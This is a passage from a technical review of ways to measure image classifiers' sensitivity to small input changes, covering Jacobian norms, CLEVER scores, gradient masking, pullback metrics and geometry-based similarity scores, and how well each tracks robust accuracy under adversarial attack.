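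Compressing a layer can therefore make a network more robust if it removes directions that only an attacker would use, and less robust if it forces useful features to share directions. Stevinson and colleagues point out that features can overlap in entirely different ways in two final layers of the same rank, giving the layers different weaknesses. None of these experiments directly changed the dimension of the perceptual manifolds. One way to test its effect would be to train a network to be less confident on noise and other meaningless inputs, without showing it any attacked images, and then measure its robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

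## Measuring how strongly one model responds to small input changes

A layer's Jacobian with respect to the input directly describes how far the layer's output moves when the input changes. The dimension of the layer's clean representations and their similarity to another model's do not measure this. The Jacobian's size can be estimated without a second model or an attack. The estimate is easy to misread, though, because it also depends on the scale of the layer and may hold only for very small input changes.

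### Estimating the size of a Jacobian

Multiplying the Jacobian J by a few vectors is enough to estimate the two usual measures of its size, the Frobenius norm and the spectral norm, without computing every entry. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which J stretches any input change.

To estimate the Frobenius norm, draw a vector v whose entries are independent standard normal numbers. One unit's response is the sum of Jᵢⱼvⱼ over all inputs j. After squaring and averaging over many draws, the cross terms cancel and only the sum of Jᵢⱼ² remains. Adding up the units gives

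average of ‖Jv‖² = (Frobenius norm of J)².

This is a form of the Hutchinson estimator, which, as *Unrolled gradients in disguise* (2026) notes, needs only vector products. The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a layer or the output, and put the network in its test mode.
2. For an input x, draw v and compute [φ(x + hv) − φ(x)] / h, where φ is the layer's output and h is small. This approximates Jv. (Automatic differentiation gives Jv without the approximation.)
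3. Average the squared length of the result over several draws, and take the square root. This is the Frobenius norm.
4. For the spectral norm, start from a random v of length 1. Compute Jv, multiply the result by the transpose of J, rescale to length 1, and repeat. The length of Jv rises towards the spectral norm. This method is called power iteration.
5. Repeat for a few hundred test inputs or more, and report the spread as well as the average.

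The Jacobian in an earlier example has rows (3, 4) and (1, 2). Its Frobenius norm is √(9 + 16 + 1 + 4), or 5.48. We can find its spectral norm by power iteration, starting from v = (1, 0). Then Jv is (3, 1), which has length 3.16, and multiplying by the transpose of J gives (10, 14). Rescaling this to length 1 gives (0.58, 0.81), which J stretches to length 5.46, already the correct spectral norm to two decimals. Power iteration takes longer when the two largest stretching factors are close together, and stopping early gives too low a value.

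Fewer draws are needed when the model's sensitivity is spread across many input directions. Rajput uses 50 directions and a step of 0.01. With 50 normal draws, the estimate of the squared Frobenius norm at one input has a typical error of 20% if a single direction dominates, but only about 1% if 400 directions contribute equally.

Step size and pixel units can both distort a comparison between models. A standard normal v for a CIFAR-10 image has length about 55, so a step of h = 0.01 moves the image by 0.55, which is more than the usual Euclidean attack limit. Halving h until the result stops changing is safer. Many networks divide pixel values by a constant such as 0.225 before the first layer. A derivative with respect to the divided values is less than a quarter of the derivative with respect to the original pixels, so all models should use the same units.

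Fifty draws require 51 forward passes per image. One round of power iteration takes about as much compute as one step of PGD, so these measurements take about as long as a basic attack and far less time than AutoAttack. For a model with ten class scores, ten backward passes give the entire Jacobian exactly.

Random directions are a poor way to find the spectral norm, because in thousands of dimensions they almost never point close to the most sensitive direction. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* with a related score, the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that weights a model's gradients by its class probabilities. With access to gradients, they got 5.95 for a ResNet-18 on medical images and 0.73 for one on CIFAR-100. Using only random changes to the pixels, they got 0.0056 and 0.0032. The medical-image model scored higher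 both times, but the ratio between the two scores fell from about eight to less than two.

### The same average response, a different worst case

Two layers, each with 3,072 inputs and at least as many units, can have Jacobians with the same Frobenius norm of 10 but different singular values. A Jacobian's singular values are the factors by which it stretches input changes along a set of perpendicular directions, and their squares add up to the squared Frobenius norm. One Jacobian could have a single non-zero singular value of 10, while the other has 3,072 equal singular values of 10/√3,072, or about 0.18.

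Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 added to each pixel moves each layer's output by a root-mean-square distance of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. The noise has a length of about 0.55. An attacker who makes a change of that length in the worst direction moves the first layer's output by 0.55 × 10 = 5.5, about 55 times as far as the second layer's, which moves by at most 0.55 × 0.18 = 0.1.

A small noise test might miss the danger, because one noise draw in ten changes the first layer's output by less than 0.013, while every draw changes the second layer's output by almost exactly 0.1.

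The Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, J, is at most √r times its spectral norm, where r is the number of non-zero singular values. This limit is about 3.2 times for ten class scores and 22.6 times for a 512-unit layer, so the choice of norm matters most in wide layers. The Frobenius norm is suited to measuring sensitivity to random noise, and the spectral norm to attacks that limit the Euclidean size of the input change. Both norms summarise the pullback metric, JᵀJ, which can also be used to compare two models' sensitivity in each input direction.

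The concentration of sensitivity in a few directions is not enough to measure robustness. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) attacked four networks that approximate a heat exchanger simulation, all with errors between 1.3% and 1.5% before the attack. In one network the sensitivity lay almost entirely in one direction, and in another it was spread over about four. When the attack could change ten of the 102 inputs, it pushed the error above 30% in 29.6% of test cases for the first network and in 100% for the second. Roy and colleagues explain that the first network can only output combinations of a few fixed patterns, which limits its error.

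### Dividing the margin by its gradient

Multiplying every activation in a layer by 10 and dividing the weights applied to those activations by 10 makes the layer's Jacobian norm ten times as large. But the network's outputs, its robust accuracy and its CKA with any other network all stay the same.

A hidden layer's Jacobian norm can hide a real difference in robustness. Suppose model A(x) = x₁ computes 10x₁ in its hidden layer and multiplies the result by 0.1 in its readout. The hidden layer's Jacobian norm is 10, almost the same as the 10.05 of model B(x) = x₁ + 10x₂. Yet at (1, 0), flipping A's answer takes a change about ten times as large as flipping B's. If A's hidden layer computed 100x₁ and its readout multiplied by 0.01, A would look about ten times as sensitive as B.

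Dividing the Jacobian norm by the typical length of the centred activations removes the scaling factor, but sensitive units that don't affect the readout still raise the result. Measuring at the output excludes these units, but output scores also have an arbitrary scale.

The remedy is to compare the margin with its own gradient. The margin, m(x), is the gap between the score of the predicted class and that of a rival. Treating it as linear near x, as DeepFool does, gives the estimated distance to the boundary, where ‖·‖₂ is Euclidean length and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries:

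Euclidean distance ≈ m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖₂
per-pixel distance ≈ m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖₁

Rescaling the scores or a hidden layer does not change these ratios. A first estimate of robust accuracy is the share of test images that are classified correctly and whose smallest ratio over all rival classes is above ε.

The norm in the denominator has to match the threat model, because the wrong one can reverse a ranking. Here are two models with the same margin at one image:

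| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient of the margin | 3,072 entries of 0.02 | 30 entries of 0.5, the rest zero |
| Euclidean length of the gradient | 1.11 | 2.74 |
| Estimated Euclidean distance | 1.80 | 0.73 |
| Sum of absolute entries | 61.4 | 15 |
| Estimated per-pixel distance | 0.033 (8.3/255) | 0.133 (34/255) |

P is more than twice as robust as Q to Euclidean changes, but Q is four times as robust as P to per-pixel changes.

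Within a single hardened model, the margin (the gap between the two highest scores) can by itself be a good guide to which inputs are fragile. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) compared the margin with the distance to the decision boundary, which they estimated with the FAB attack on 10,000 test images. The two were strongly correlated, at up to 0.86, in most of the hardened CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models they tested. The correlation was weaker in two CIFAR-10 models, both trained with methods designed to enlarge margins.

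A strong correlation suggests that the gradient of the margin varies little between inputs in those models. It doesn't make margins comparable between models, because their scores may be on different scales. A large margin also doesn't guarantee robustness. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proves that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large margin and an arbitrarily small loss at a point while being arbitrarily sensitive nearby.

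### The steepest slope nearby

The slope a short distance from an input can be much steeper than the gradient at the input itself. A local Lipschitz constant, L, is the steepest slope anywhere within a chosen radius R of the input. If the margin m(x) falls by at most L per unit of distance, it cannot reach zero before distance m(x)/L, so the prediction stays the same up to m(x)/L or R, whichever is smaller.

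The Lipschitz constant L provides a guarantee, while the ratio at a single point is only an estimate. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) explains that computing L exactly for a neural network is intractable. A constant that covers all possible inputs is also usually too large to be informative.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed estimating L by sampling. Their score, CLEVER, works as follows for one image and one rival class:

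1. Pick 1,024 random points within distance R of the image, compute the gradient of the margin at each, and keep the largest norm.
2. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, a standard model for the maxima of bounded quantities, and take its upper end as the estimate of L.
4. Divide the margin at the image by this estimate, and cap the result at R.

The image's score is the smallest score over all rival classes. With these settings, scoring each rival class requires computing 512,000 gradients, far more than an ordinary attack needs. Smaller samples require less computation. The *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) includes an implementation of the score.

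Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER with the smallest changes found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong attack for Euclidean distances. The table gives their averages over 100 test images. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits. Distillation and bounded activations were two defences of the time.

| Network | Attack distance, MNIST | CLEVER, MNIST | Attack distance, CIFAR-10 | CLEVER, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
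| Fully connected | 1.113 | 0.819 | 0.253 | 0.219 |
| Convolutional | 1.500 | 0.721 | 0.195 | 0.072 |
| Convolutional, distilled | 1.548 | 0.865 | 0.285 | 0.130 |
| Convolutional, bounded activations | 1.337 | 0.833 | 0.159 | 0.045 |

On CIFAR-10, CLEVER and the attack rank the same two networks as most fragile but order the other two differently. On MNIST, the plain convolutional network is the second most robust under attack but the least robust by CLEVER score. Four networks per dataset are too few to estimate a correlation, but CLEVER scores do not always rank models as attacks do.

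CLEVER estimates a lower bound on the size of the input change needed to alter a network's prediction, but the estimate is not guaranteed to be a valid bound. A true lower bound can't exceed the change made by a successful attack. On ImageNet, the estimate exceeded that change for up to 25% of images with the Inception-v3 network and up to 4% with two other networks.

The sampling may be part of the problem. Weng and colleagues set the radius R to 5. In a 3,072-dimensional Euclidean ball of that size, 99.8% of random points are more than 4.99 from the centre. The attack on the convolutional CIFAR-10 network succeeded at an average distance of only 0.195. CLEVER's gradients therefore come almost entirely from images about 25 times farther from the original than the attack's images, and in random directions rather than the ones an attacker would choose.

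### When a fragile model has no gradient

Any measure based on derivatives can fail when a network's gradients are too small, too noisy or pointing the wrong way. In gradient masking, such gradients make a model resist gradient-based attacks even though harmful input changes still exist.

In a simple example from *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018), the inputs to an arbitrary fragile network are rounded up to the nearest 1/255 before the first layer. The rounding hardly affects predictions, because ordinary images already store colours in steps of that size. But the rounding function is flat between steps, so its derivative is zero at almost every point.

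If model B's inputs go through this staircase, moving x₂ by about 0.1 still flips the model's answer at (1, 0). But its Jacobian norm is now zero, so the ratio of margin to gradient is infinite and CLEVER returns its maximum, R. The theory behind CLEVER rules out jumps like those in the staircase. Goodfellow shows that replacing the jumps with very steep ramps satisfies the theory, but CLEVER still fails because random sampling will almost certainly miss the ramps if they are narrow enough.

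*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), by the score's developers, replies that CLEVER uses raw class scores, which do not saturate as probabilities do, and samples many points, so some are likely to fall outside a small flat region. The paper accepts that layers without a usable derivative remain a concern.

Gradients can also vanish without any deliberate defence. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, measured the gradient of the loss for 10,000 ImageNet images. An ordinary ResNet-50 withstood ten-step PGD on 0.25% of them. For those images, the average sum of absolute gradient entries was 0.03, compared with 3,021 for the rest. The network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.00%, so it was not robust on these images despite their tiny gradients. It was probably so confident about them that PGD had no useful gradient to follow.

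High confidence can distort a sensitivity score in the same way. With two classes, the score used by Zhang, Li and colleagues equals p(1 − p)‖∇m‖², where p is the probability of the predicted class and m is the margin between the class scores. If the margin is 2 and its gradient has length 1, the score is 0.105. Multiplying the class scores by ten raises the margin to 20 and the gradient's length to 10, but p(1 − p) shrinks so much that the score falls to 0.0000002. The model then looks about half a million times more robust, even though it predicts the same class as before for every input.

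Some simple checks can expose masking. One is to compare the derivative with the response to changes of several sizes, up to the limit in the threat model. For the staircase, a change of 0.05 in x₂ moves B's output by about 0.5, even though the derivative is zero. Another is to run an attack that uses no gradients, such as Square Attack. A third is to keep raising the attack limit, which should eventually reduce accuracy to zero. If accuracy levels off well above zero, the attack is failing for some reason other than robustness.

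### Curvature and finite changes

Even an informative gradient describes how the margin changes only near the original input. Suppose the margin is 1 and initially falls by 1 per unit of distance as the input moves in some direction, so the estimated distance to the boundary is 1. If the slope steepens by 6 per unit of distance, the margin after a distance t is 1 − t − 3t², which reaches zero at t ≈ 0.43. If the slope instead flattens by 1 per unit of distance, the margin is 1 − t + 0.5t², which never falls below 0.5, so moving in that direction never changes the answer.

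A limit on curvature turns the estimate into a guarantee. If g is the length of the gradient at the input and the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, the margin m cannot reach zero before distance

r = [√(g² + 2βm) − g] / β.

With g = m = 1 and β = 6, this is 0.43 again. As β shrinks to zero, r approaches the first-order estimate, m/g. For an attack limit ε, the first-order estimate of the largest fall in the margin is gε, and curvature can add at most βε²/2. Curvature can therefore be ignored when βε is much smaller than 2g.

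The gradient can also make a model look more fragile than it is. The function x + 0.01 sin(1000x) has a slope of 11 at zero, but moving x from 0 to 0.5 changes its value by between 0.49 and 0.51. The slope at zero holds only for changes of about a thousandth, far smaller than most threat models allow.

A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged, so a network built from these units is made of linear pieces. Its second derivative is zero almost everywhere, because its gradient changes only where the pieces meet. A better way to measure its curvature is to compare the gradients at x and x + δ, where δ is as large as the threat model allows.

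Steady gradients alone don't show that a network is robust. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded 20-step PGD attacks on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and measured the loss and the angle between successive gradients at each step. The angle indicates how smooth the loss is along the attack's path. Both measures looked similar for two adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracies. The number of steps before the first error distinguished the networks better, but counting those steps requires running the attack.

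Smoother components are also not always better. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied the curvature of the activation function, the nonlinear step inside each unit, in adversarially trained CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks. Accuracy under AutoAttack was highest when the activation's maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10, and lower outside that range. They trained only one network per setting. They explain the result by how the loss curves as the weights change, so it does not show how much curvature with respect to the input is desirable.

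### How well sensitivity tracks robust accuracy

Input sensitivity differs most clearly between ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared publicly available ImageNet models, including two sizes of the Swin transformer. In the table, the gradient norm is the average sum of the absolute entries in the loss gradient, and attacks can change each pixel by at most 4/255.

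| Architecture | Training | Gradient norm | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 3,013 | 76.35% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 56.8 | 63.99% | 34.96% |
| Swin-B | Standard | 3,892 | 84.84% | 0.00% |
| Swin-B | Adversarial | 37.4 | 76.86% | 56.16% |
| Swin-L | Standard | 2,408 | 86.13% | 0.00% |
| Swin-L | Adversarial | 33.7 | 78.53% | 59.56% |

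Adversarial training reduced the gradient norm by a factor of 53 to 104. Among the three adversarially trained models, those with lower norms have higher robust accuracy, but they also have higher clean accuracy and differ in architecture or size. The three ordinary models all have zero accuracy under this attack, so it can't be used to test whether differences in their gradient norms correspond to differences in robustness.

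Training with a gradient penalty gives stronger evidence that sensitivity matters. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin-B on clean images only, adding the gradient norm to the loss. Its robust accuracy was 51.58%, compared with 56.12% for adversarial training and zero for standard training. The penalised and adversarially trained models had nearly the same clean accuracy, 77.78% and 77.20%. Most of the robustness of adversarial training can therefore come from lowering sensitivity at clean images.

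The result depended on the activation function. With the same penalty, a ResNet-50 with smooth GELU units reached 30.00% robust accuracy, but one with ReLU units reached only 6.82%. The ReLU network's clean accuracy also fell to 16.94%, so the training itself seems to have failed. Its low robust accuracy is therefore not evidence that a ReLU network with small gradients would be fragile.

Two studies compared networks with similar clean accuracy, so clean accuracy cannot explain the differences they found in robustness. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) tested two fully connected CIFAR-10 networks that were both 45% accurate on clean images. The upper bounds on their Lipschitz constants were 15.2 and 7,618.8. On 2,000 test images, the network with the lower bound stayed more accurate as the attacks' maximum Euclidean size increased. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025)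 compared a standard network with one trained under a Jacobian penalty, both at least 98% accurate. The penalised network had smaller local Lipschitz estimates and failed less often at every attack radius tested. Each study compared only one pair of networks.

Comparisons across architectures are less consistent. Zhang, Li and colleagues estimated local Lipschitz constants for four CIFAR-10 models using 500 images, then attacked the models with 20-step attacks limited to 8/255:

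| Model | Local Lipschitz estimate | Carlini–Wagner success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.47 | 54.55% | 94.81% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.29 | 22.97% | 89.19% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.25 | 39.39% | 96.97% |
| VGG-16 | 0.07 | 14.29% | 55.95% |

VGG-16 had the lowest estimated sensitivity and was the hardest to attack. The vision transformer, ViT-B/16, had a lower estimate than ResNet-18, but both attacks succeeded against the transformer more often. PGD succeeded against it more often than against any other model. The estimates do not take margins into account, so smaller margins may explain why the transformer was easier to attack than ResNet-18.

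The apparent benefit of lower sensitivity also depends on which attack is used to test the model. In the same study, training a ResNet-18 against the Carlini–Wagner attack lowered its Lipschitz estimate by 42%, from 0.50 to 0.29. That attack's success rate fell from 93.64% to 29.60%, but PGD still succeeded on 86.67% of images.

Other properties of the gradient matter besides its size. In another experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin-B to align the gradients of its class scores with the edges in each image, without penalising their size. Robust accuracy rose from zero to 35.02%, although the training may also have shrunk the gradients. A model can also have a small Jacobian but a poorly organised representation. Of the five CIFAR-10 transformers that Rajput compared, the adversarially trained one had the lowest Jacobian norm but the worst class layout.

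## Comparing two models' sensitivity direction by direction

Two models can have Jacobians of the same size and still respond to different input changes. One might react to fine noise and the other to shifts in colour, and neither the Frobenius norm nor the spectral norm would show the difference. The pullback metric describes how strongly a layer responds to a small input change in any direction, and it can be compared between layers with different numbers of units.

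### The ellipse of equally noticeable changes

Let J be the Jacobian of a layer at one input. A small input change v moves the representation by about Jv, and the squared length of that movement is

‖Jv‖² = vᵀ(JᵀJ)v.

The matrix M = JᵀJ is the pullback metric. It expresses distances in the layer in terms of changes to the input. The layer's sensitivity to v, written d(v), is the length ‖Jv‖ = √(vᵀMv).

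The Jacobian with rows (3, 4) and (1, 2) has a pullback metric with rows (10, 14) and (14, 20). A change (v₁, v₂) therefore moves the representation by a squared distance of

10v₁² + 28v₁v₂ + 20v₂².

The input changes that move the representation by one unit form an ellipse. Its axes point along the eigenvectors of M, and each half-axis has length 1/√λ, where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue. Here the eigenvalues are 29.87 and 0.134, so moving the representation by one unit takes a change of length 0.18 in the direction (0.58, 0.82) and 2.73 in the direction (0.82, −0.58).

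Whether a change is noticeable also depends on noise. Suppose that an observer sees the layer's activations with random noise added, and let p(r | x) be the probability of the noisy response r to the input x. The Fisher information matrix is the average of ggᵀ over the noisy responses, where g is the gradient of log p(r | x) with respect to the input. If the noise is Gaussian with a fixed covariance matrix Σ, this simplifies to

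JᵀΣ⁻¹J.

With this matrix in place of M, d(v) is the distance between the average responses to x and x + v, measured in standard deviations of the noise. All changes with d(v) = 1 are equally noticeable. For any such change, an ideal observer who sees one response, and knows that the input is as likely to have changed as not, judges correctly whether it changed 69% of the time.

If every unit has independent noise of the same size, the Fisher matrix is M divided by the noise variance, so the ellipse keeps its shape. Unequal noise changes the shape. For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 5 in the first unit and 1 in the second, the most noticeable direction becomes (0.47, 0.88), and the threshold there is 0.41 instead of 0.18.

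*A Metric for Three-Dimensional Color Discrimination Derived from V1 Population Fisher Information* (2026) uses such ellipsoids to describe which colour differences are detectable from the spike counts of neurons in the visual cortex. Most trained networks have no noise to measure, so *Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions* (Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2024) assumes equal Gaussian noise in every unit, which turns the Fisher matrix back into the pullback metric.

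### Layers of different widths

A pullback metric has one row and one column per input value, so for CIFAR-10 it is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix whether the layer has 64 units or 2,048. A given entry refers to the same two colour values for both layers, so their metrics can be compared without matching units. Rotating or reordering the units also leaves the metric unchanged. If Q is the rotation or reordering matrix, the new Jacobian is QJ, and (QJ)ᵀ(QJ) = JᵀQᵀQJ = JᵀJ.

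Shifting a group of representations by a constant also leaves the metric unchanged, because the derivative of a constant is zero. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani, 2026) proves this for the kind of shift that drove CKA towards zero in tests by Davari and colleagues.

The drawback is the matrix's size, which exceeds 22 billion entries for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. Researchers avoid computing it in full by searching for a few informative directions or by choosing a set of directions in advance.

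### Directions that distinguish models

In *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017) looked for the informative directions of a single model. They took the eigenvectors of its Fisher matrix with the largest and smallest eigenvalues, which are the model's predictions of the most and least noticeable changes to an image. These eigenvectors, called eigen-distortions, were quite different for several models that matched human ratings of image quality equally well. People's judgments of how severe the distortions looked varied substantially between models.

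Comparing two models' eigen-distortions can miss a difference between the models. Suppose model 1 has sensitivities of 10, 5 and 1 along three perpendicular directions, and model 2 has sensitivities of 10, 2 and 1 along the same directions. Both models have the first and third directions as their eigen-distortions, so the comparison doesn't show that their sensitivities differ along the second.

Generalised eigen-distortions, which Feather and colleagues credit to Zhou and colleagues (2023), reveal such differences. They are the directions u that maximise and minimise the ratio d₁(u)/d₂(u), and they solve M₁u = λM₂u, where λ is the squared ratio. In the example, the largest ratio is 2.5, along the second direction, and the smallest is 1.

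This method handles only two models at a time. Ten models would make 45 pairs and need 90 distortions. Feather and colleagues use just two distortions, u and v, for any number of models. For each model, they calculate

log [d(u) / d(v)],

and they choose u and v to give this log ratio the largest possible variance across the models. The distance between two models is the difference between their log ratios. With only two models, the best u and v are the generalised eigen-distortions.

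Finding these principal distortions took 2,500 steps of gradient ascent per image in most experiments and required no further training of the networks. In four models of early vision, two random distortions produced similar log ratios, while the principal distortions produced widely different ones.

The ratio can be large even when both models respond weakly. If one model has a sensitivity of 0.01 to some direction and another has 0.0001, the ratio is 100, but neither model would be easy to attack along that direction. A layer with 2,048 units has no first-order response to most directions in an image of 150,528 values, so some ratios could in principle be infinite. Feather and colleagues suggest adding a small constant to the diagonal of each matrix if this causes problems, though it did not in their experiments.

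### Adversarial training and stylised images

Feather and colleagues applied the method to layers of two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50, using 100 ImageNet images from different classes. The principal distortions showed that AlexNet was more sensitive to changes in textured or high-contrast parts of an image, and ResNet50 to changes in smooth parts. The same difference appeared in three copies of each network with different starting weights. Adding a distortion to an image tended to change only the prediction of the network that was more sensitive to it.

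The researchers then added a version of each network hardened against changes of Euclidean length up to 3. Across the 26 layers of the four networks, the principal distortions now separated hardened from standard networks, regardless of architecture. Most layers of the standard networks were more sensitive to the distortion that looked like unstructured noise, while most layers of the hardened networks were more sensitive to the other, which consisted of smooth changes in patches of colour or shading around edges.

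Training on stylised images did not have this effect. Stylized ImageNet changes the texture of each photograph but keeps its content, so networks trained on it learn to rely less on texture. When these networks replaced the hardened ones, the principal distortions again separated AlexNet from ResNet50. Lipshutz, Feather and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiating image representations in terms of their local geometry*, interpret this as a sign that stylised training changed local sensitivity less than architecture did. The training may still have changed local sensitivity, because the method picks out only the largest difference among the chosen models.

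The adversarial training result is a useful clue to what hardening does, but it shows only that the hardened networks were less sensitive to noise relative to their sensitivity to smooth colour changes. A network that responded a hundred times as strongly to both would have the same log ratio. Feather and colleagues also don't relate the log ratios to robust accuracy, so it is unknown whether the ratios would rank several hardened networks correctly.

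### The Spectral Riemannian Alignment Score

Principal distortions are different for every image. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani instead average the pullback metric over many images before comparing models. Their Spectral Riemannian Alignment Score (S-RAS) works as follows:

1. Choose a family of changes, made up of K perpendicular directions in input space. Put them in the columns of a matrix P.
2. For each image, compute the layer's response to every direction in the family, JP. The product (JP)ᵀ(JP) is a K × K version of the pullback metric that covers only the chosen family.
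3. Average these matrices over the images to get G.
4. Add a small amount to each diagonal entry of G, so that no direction has a sensitivity of exactly zero. In the layer-matching test below, this was a ten-thousandth of the average diagonal entry.
5. For two models, solve G₁u = λG₂u to get K values of λ. If δ is the root mean square of their logarithms, the score is e^(−δ).

A score of 1 means the averaged matrices are identical. If one layer outputs (x₁, x₂) and another outputs (x₁, 10x₂), the first layer's matrix has diagonal entries of 1 and 1, and the second's has 1 and 100. The logarithms of λ then have absolute values of 0 and 4.6, so δ is 3.26 and the score is 0.04.

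A high score limits how much two models can differ in their average squared response to any type of random change within the family. For a score S and a family of K directions, these averages can differ by a factor of at most (1/S)^√K. The limit is much looser for large families. With a score of 0.9, the factor is 1.8 for 32 directions but 18.5 for 768.

The guarantee applies to averages over images, which can hide a weakness. Suppose a family has 100 directions and model 1 responds to only one of them at each image, with a gain of 10. If each direction is the sensitive one for an equal share of images, every diagonal entry of the average matrix is 10²/100 = 1. Model 2 responds to all 100 directions with a gain of 1 at every image, so it has the same average matrix, and S-RAS is 1. But an attacker who chooses the best direction for each image can get a response ten times as large from model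 1 as from model 2.

Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani first repeated the layer-matching test of Kornblith and colleagues with ten small CIFAR-10 networks. Each network had eight layers, so random guessing would find the matching layer 12.5% of the time.

| Score | Layers matched correctly |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 94.4% |
| RBF CKA | 94.0% |
| S-RAS, 768 principal components of the images | 93.8% |
| S-RAS, 768 random directions | 85.1% |
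| S-RAS without total sensitivity, 768 principal components | 78.1% |
| Procrustes distance | 66.0% |

S-RAS therefore passes this basic check, but it does no better than CKA, which needs no derivatives. Success at matching layers is weak evidence that a measure captures robustness, as the example of CKA shows.

The family that matched layers best, the leading principal components, may be a poor choice for finding weaknesses. These are the directions in which natural images vary most, and a model can be fragile in other directions. For example, the models A(x) = x₁ and B(x) = x₁ + 10x₂ differ only in their sensitivity to x₂. If x₂ barely varies in the data, the leading principal component is x₁, and a family with only this direction gives an S-RAS of exactly 1. Adding x₂ lowers the score almost to 0.

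### Separating standard from hardened networks

A second experiment used the averaged matrices to design image changes intended to affect standard and adversarially trained networks differently. All the networks were ResNet-18 models for CIFAR-10, and the adversarially trained ones used PGD, TRADES or MART. The changes came from a family of 32 smooth warps, which bend an image slightly without adding noise.

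For each pair of training methods, Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani averaged the matrices within each group of models and subtracted one average from the other. The eigenvectors of this difference that have the largest positive and negative eigenvalues are the warps to which one group responds more strongly than the other. They took two eigenvectors of each sign and applied these warps to new images and to models they had not used to design them, with an average displacement of half a pixel or one pixel.

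They measured how much each warp reduced the margin of the correct class. Each model's score was the average reduction from the warps expected to affect the first group more, minus the average from those expected to affect the second group more. A larger separation between the groups' scores means the groups differed more in the expected way.

| Pair of training methods | Separation |
|---|---|
| Standard and TRADES | 1.22 |
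| Standard and MART | 1.14 |
| Standard and PGD | 0.99 |
| PGD and TRADES | 0.28 |
| TRADES and MART | 0.22 |
| PGD and MART | −0.01 |

There were three controls: warps chosen from random candidates, warps to which both groups were sensitive, and warps designed after shuffling the models' group labels. In all three comparisons of standard and hardened networks, the designed warps did better than every control in all ten splits of the models into design and test sets. In an earlier comparison of ResNet-18 with a small vision transformer, the designed warps had a separation of 1.10, compared with 0.43, 0.31 and 0.03 for the controls.

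These results are good evidence that hardened networks respond differently to small warps, and that the difference extends to new images and models. TRADES is furthest from standard training, but this doesn't show that it is the most robust method, because each pair has its own set of warps and the six separations don't share a common scale. Ordinary networks also tend to be more confident than hardened ones, and the reductions in margin aren't divided by the margin itself, so larger margins could account for part of the separation.

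The weak PGD–MART result is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani selected the hardened models by robust accuracy but do not report the accuracies, so the two methods may have produced equally robust networks, or networks that differ in robustness but respond alike to warps. The similarity ranking again depends on the measure, since PGD and TRADES were the most similar pair by STIR but are the least similar of the hardened pairs by this measure.

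These networks were also not trained to resist warps. PGD, TRADES and MART training changed each colour value by at most 8/255, but moving a sharp edge by one pixel can change the values beside it by far more.

S-RAS can compare the networks directly, without warps. Several measures strongly separated the training methods in that comparison, so Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani put more weight on the warps. Telling a standard network from a hardened one is therefore an easy test. Distinguishing between hardened networks with different robust accuracies would be a harder and more useful test.

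### Metric similarity analysis

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, compare the two metrics at each input first and average afterwards. At one input, they solve the same equation, M₁u = λM₂u, and calculate

similarity = √(smallest λ / largest λ).

Metric similarity analysis (MSA) is the average of this number over a surface of inputs. It ranges from 0 to 1. For the layers (x₁, x₂) and (x₁, 10x₂), the values of λ differ by a factor of 100, so the similarity is 0.1.

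The formula is closely related to principal distortions. For two models, the largest possible difference between their log ratios is d = ½ log(λ_max/λ_min), and the MSA similarity at an input is e^(−d). In the example, d is 2.3, so the similarity is about 0.1.

MSA can give the opposite result from a score based on where representations lie. Rolling a flat sheet into a cylinder changes the positions of its points but preserves the lengths of small movements along it, so MSA gives the sheet and the cylinder a similarity of 1. The Procrustes distance, which compares positions, approaches its maximum as the sheet gets longer and wraps around the cylinder more times.

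The opposite case is more relevant to robustness. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino add fine ripples to a flat sheet, so that the points hardly move but the slopes change greatly. As the ripples get smaller and steeper, the Procrustes distance and the MSA similarity both go to 0. The slope can reach about 100 even when the ripples move each point by at most 0.014.

But those ripples don't make the layer easier to attack, because the rippled output never differs from the flat one by more than 0.014. Like other measures based on derivatives, MSA can respond to slopes that hold only over tiny distances.

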